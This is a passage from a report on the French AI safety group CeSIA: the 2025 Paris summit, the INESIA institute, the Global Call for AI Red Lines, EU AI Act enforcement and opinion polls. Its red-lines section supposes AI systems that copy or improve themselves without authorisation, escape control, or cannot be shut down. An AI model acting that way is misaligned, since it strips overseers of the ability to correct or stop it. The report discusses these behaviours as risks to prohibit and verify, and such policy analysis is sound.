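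The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's declaration. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusion, diversity and the environment. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that hasty legislation could kill AI. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Unlike the American objection, this was fairly close to the safety groups' complaint.

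The main result for the French government was €109 billion of promised investment in AI in France, which President Emmanuel Macron announced. Private investors had promised to spend the money over several years on infrastructure, chiefly the data centres that train and run AI models. Macron presented French nuclear power as an attraction for investors, saying "plug, baby, plug". He described a European model of AI that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS points out that this description left out safety and fundamental rights, on which the EU had based its own policy since 2020.

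The governments did not found the World AI Organization that the commission had proposed. The commission had also wanted a fund of €500 million a year, and a few days before the summit, the chairman of the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee had spoken of €2.5 billion over five years, the same rate. The fund was created in a smaller form as Current AI, a foundation with public and private backers that started with €400 million.

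Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague. Many of the civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were very disappointed. AI systems had become much more capable in the fifteen months between the two summits, and the critics thought governments should have become more cautious in response. Companies' progress on safety also got little attention. Many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so, but none presented its framework at the summit, and several used the stage to show new products.

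### The organisers' defence

Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained its aims to the foreign affairs committee on 5 February, before any of this criticism. She wanted to make AI concrete by showing what it could do in medicine, industry, education and climate policy. She also had what she called a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI. Asked what single result she hoped for, she replied that the summit was too broad to reduce to one.

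She did not discuss loss of control. She said that the more people understood and experimented with AI, the more they would see that it was "not science fiction" but a practical tool with advantages and drawbacks. The deputies asked about energy, jobs, schools, child abuse, racist and sexist bias, foreign interference and the Chinese company DeepSeek, but none pressed her on loss of control during the two-hour session. Only Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, mentioned existential risk, and he described opinion as split between techno-optimists and alarmists. CeSIA and its allies would have needed at least a few deputies on the committee willing to ask about the subject, and the session suggests they did not yet have them.

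The fullest defence after the event came from Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI and digital affairs, on 18 March. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), she called the summit an "immense success". She argued that AI would change too much to be left to a few large companies, and that countries without AI companies should share in the benefits and the decisions. She listed the declaration, Current AI and a coalition to reduce the environmental impact of AI as progress. She added that the British had been closely involved in the preparations and that France still hoped to win them over.

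This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that Bletchley was too exclusive, but not to Amodei or the Future of Life Institute, who objected to what the governments had agreed to do. In her opening statement, Chappaz discussed security in terms of cyberattacks, disinformation and the protection of infrastructure. She also promised to apply the EU's AI Act in a way that favoured innovation, and repeated the French view that it should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. Safety groups usually want some rules for the most powerful models whatever their use, because a model that escapes control could do harm that its developers never intended.

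### INESIA and the question of influence

France took its most important measure on AI safety ten days before the summit, on 31 January 2025, when the government created INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. It brings together four existing public bodies: ANSSI, LNE, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a state office that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly. INESIA has no legal structure of its own and works through its members.

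In late 2024, CeSIA said that it was advising the government on a national evaluation body and had close links with LNE, which it expected to set the body up. LNE and ANSSI, two of INESIA's four members, had both taken part in CeSIA's round tables before the institute existed. CeSIA's forecast was only partly right, since LNE became a member of INESIA but does not lead it.

The idea also had other sources. In March 2024, the earliest date CeSIA gives for its founding, the AI commission called for a national capacity to evaluate advanced systems. Before the summit, the Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank with strong links to business, asked for a French AI authority that would evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced systems and help companies manage those risks. Britain had set up an AI safety institute in 2023, and the EU's AI Act was about to create demand for evaluators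 in every member state. France would therefore probably have created something like INESIA even without CeSIA.

CeSIA may still have influenced details such as which risks the institute studies or how seriously its staff take loss of control. Evidence of this would be an official crediting CeSIA's advice, or a passage in INESIA's plans that came from it. The available official accounts contain neither. INESIA also does not seem to have been central to how ministers presented their AI policy, since Chappaz did not mention it in her opening statement to the committee less than seven weeks after the institute was created.

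CeSIA had asked for red lines on AI, but the governments adopted none in Paris. CeSIA then sought them through an international appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

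## CeSIA's campaign for international red lines

HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Segerie on the reasoning behind the Global Call. If nations cannot yet agree on what they want to do with AI, he said, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do." A ban requires less agreement among governments than a common policy does, because rivals who disagree about nearly everything else may still want to avoid the same disaster.

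The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, gives ten examples of possible bans. Six concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and four concern what AI systems can do. The organisers don't endorse any particular example and leave the wording to scientists and diplomats. They say a treaty would need a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. Three of their examples show that these requirements would be hard to meet.

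The first red line is a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep this decision. The launch order is easy to define, but the software a commander uses to judge whether an attack is under way could matter almost as much. Verifying the ban would also require inspecting some of a state's most secret systems, which no nuclear power is likely to allow, so the ban would rest mostly on trust.

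A ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation would be easier to test. Evaluators can put a model in a sealed network and see whether it copies itself. National AI safety institutes could do this work, or an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites. The difficulty is defining what the ban covers. In the comments on *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, CeSIA's launch post on LessWrong, one reader objected that it might cover evolutionary algorithms, a harmless technique in which a program copies and varies candidate solutions. Another reasonably replied that such copying stays inside the program, but a treaty would have to spell out that distinction. Self-improvement is even harder to define. AI companies already use AI in their research, and a third reader asked whether having a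 person rubber-stamp the machine's decisions would satisfy the ban, which the published wording doesn't settle.

The third example, the "termination principle", would prohibit systems that nobody can shut down immediately once humans lose control of them. A company that runs a model on its own servers could use a shutdown drill to prove compliance. No such drill is possible for an open model, so a strict reading would rule out the open release of any model capable of escaping control. This conclusion, which the organisers do not draw, would be awkward for France because of its hopes for open models.

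### From an opinion article to the United Nations

The idea of international red lines came from outside CeSIA. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), Bengio and two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, were among the scientists who called for them at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. CeSIA published its own opinion article that year with Bengio's support. After the Paris summit it worked on a larger appeal, which took seven months, though some of the team had expected to finish it in ten days.

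Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call at the United Nations on 22 September 2025, during a meeting for its 80th anniversary. CeSIA organised the call with The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI, and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The launch statement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. Bengio mentioned the call at the Security Council the same week.

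By mid-2026 the campaign had more than 300 individual signatories and 90 organisations. The campaign counts 11 "former heads of state and ministers" on its website, but CeSIA described all 11 as former heads of state in a May 2026 recruitment post. The exaggeration is small, but it matters because the campaign relies heavily on the prestige of its signatories.

Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the call as individuals, but their companies did not. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company. ML4Good, Mieux Donner and EA France's Swedish counterpart also signed, but EA France did not. CeSIA found support well outside the circle that founded it. The French signatories include the climate scientist Jean Jouzel, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis and Laurence Devillers, a professor of AI at Sorbonne University.

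To attract such a broad range of signatories, the organisers left the word "extinction" out of the text. When a LessWrong reader regretted this, the organisers replied that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", which they see as the step before most of the worst outcomes. But the text also mentions disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations, so signing it does not mean that someone shares CeSIA's particular fears.

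The same breadth is the campaign's answer to people who think talk of future catastrophes distracts from present harms. The examples on its website include social scoring, sexual images of children and chatbots that pretend to be human. Including these makes it hard to argue that the campaign neglects present harms, but it also gives diplomats more to disagree about.

### The diplomatic plan for 2026

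In December 2025, CeSIA asked donors on Manifund for at least $150,000 to cover the first half of 2026, and estimated that the full year would cost about $400,000. With nine days left, nobody had pledged anything on the site.

Part of the money was for making the AI companies' own danger thresholds consistent. Several companies have published the levels of capability at which they would add protections or stop, but the levels differ. CeSIA's example is AI that speeds up AI research, for which it puts Anthropic's threshold at a doubling of the pace and OpenAI's at a fivefold increase. If only the more cautious company stops, it falls behind the other. CeSIA planned a workshop with the companies' safety teams in Singapore in January and hoped to get common definitions into European guidance afterwards.

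The rest was for diplomacy. CeSIA needed a "champion state" to sponsor a resolution, and thought France ideal because it chaired the G7 in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. It wanted the G7 leaders to promise in June to build the capacity for a coordinated slowdown in case of a serious warning, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss red lines in July, and the General Assembly to pass a resolution in September. The bid quotes a UN consultant who saw a "significant chance of success", but lists the same consultant among CeSIA's advisers and partners. It also ranks seven levels of success. The lowest is gaining and sharing insights, which would be easy to achieve, and the highest is a UN resolution that opens negotiations.

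The organisers later reported holding six workshops in five countries and being in contact with diplomats from more than twenty. They write that the same six dangers came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the campaign convened the workshops and had already published its own examples, so the agreement is less independent than they suggest.

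In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model treaty on advanced AI, prepared with more than 25 specialists in international governance and described in CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures*. CeSIA worked on the treaty's prohibitions, including those on autonomous cyberweapons, help with weapons of mass destruction and circumventing human control. A model treaty is not binding, but diplomats can use it as a draft to amend. CeSIA presented it as a continuation of the Global Call, since bans are of little use without institutions to enforce them.

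CeSIA also analysed the 1,534 submissions that governments, companies, universities and civil society groups had sent to the Global Dialogue. It found that 73% mentioned safety, nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure, and binding rules were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. CeSIA put the submissions and supporting quotations online, so anyone can check these figures. But organisations that respond to a UN consultation on AI governance are likely to favour it, and mentioning safety does not imply support for a ban.

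### What governments had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had announced no agreement on red lines. France had made an international consensus on AI safety one of the digital priorities of its G7 presidency, but CeSIA's July newsletter does not report the promise CeSIA had wanted from the June summit.

In late November the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. The United States and the European Union objected to it. Russia wrote the draft, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors,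 and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). This is not the resolution that CeSIA sought, and governments so divided over where to discuss AI are probably some way from agreeing on what to prohibit.

Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records much wider support for action on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, than the broader campaign has received, though a separate movement has worked on that issue for years. In July, China founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 member countries. It may produce international standards, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, would have little reason to accept them.

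CeSIA's funding bid proposed starting with a coalition of willing states if the major powers refused. The campaign's website cites the 1997 treaty against landmines and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons as agreements that smaller countries reached without the largest military powers. These are precedents for such a coalition, but the powers that stayed out kept their weapons. A red-lines treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave out the governments with the most control over the leading AI developers. Its members could still bar non-compliant models from their markets, which would have some effect if the coalition included the EU.

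The best-informed criticism on LessWrong was about verification. The organisers had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that enemies can cooperate. A reader pointed out that the convention had no verification measures, and that the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme straight after signing. CeSIA replied that it knew this history and had called for verification because of it. It suggested that an IAEA for AI, with the right to inspect companies, would already help a great deal, and promised to look into adding a caveat to the website. By mid-2026 the website included a better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. It still cited the biological convention without mentioning the Soviet violation.

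### European rules

CeSIA has had more to build on in the EU, where binding law already exists. Companies can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. CeSIA took part in drafting the Code and says that it incorporates CeSIA's recommendations, but neither its funding bid nor its recruitment post identifies them. The bid singles out Measure 4.1, under which each company defines the level of risk it will accept, whereas CeSIA wanted common thresholds. In July 2026, CeSIA was still complaining that developers judge themselves by limits they choose.

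CeSIA also opposed the Commission's "digital omnibus", a late-2025 proposal to simplify the rules. The Commission wanted to postpone the duties on AI used in areas such as policing and elections from August 2026 to December 2027, because technical standards were late. CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* argued that Article 41 of the Act allowed the Commission to issue temporary specifications instead. France supported the omnibus, which was close to adoption by the spring of 2026.

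On 9 July 2026, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to the president of the European Commission. Bengio, Russell and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, also signed. They asked the Commission to enforce the Act diligently from 2 August, when it would gain the power to demand documents, have models evaluated, order corrections and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. CeSIA noted that Europe requires an outside body to certify pressure cookers before they are sold, but not AI models. The letter asked for much less than the Global Call, but the Commission could grant it without a new treaty. CeSIA was unsure whether the Commission would be willing to stand up to Washington.

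### The OpinionWay poll

CeSIA commissioned a survey from the pollster OpinionWay to show that the public was on its side, and published the results in the spring of 2026. Its article *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports that 8% of French people want to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% want to slow it sharply or pause it. Almost eight in ten favour international agreements to ban uses and capabilities that threaten human life or fundamental rights, and three-quarters fear losing control of some AI systems. The article gives no sample size or fieldwork dates and quotes only fragments of the questions.

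CeSIA's claim that accelerated development unites everyone against it goes too far, because the two published answers add up to 50% and the other half of respondents chose something else or had no opinion. When asked what should guide AI above all, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% "performance and innovation", but the wording matters, since few people would readily vote against safety, rights and ethics together. An Elabe poll of 1,503 adults, conducted for the Hauts-de-France region on 1 and 2 June 2026, included a middle option. Xinhua's *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)* (2026) reports that 46% wanted strong rules even if they slowed innovation, and 43% wanted rules that balanced regulation with innovation.

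The worry is probably real, because a poll that CeSIA did not fund also found it. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité par l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a Public First survey for Politico in which 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. CeSIA went further and told the government that the government had a "democratic mandate" to act at the G7. The published answers do not show how people rank AI against wages or health care, or what they would give up for slower AI development. A minister deciding whether to put political effort into a treaty would want to know both.
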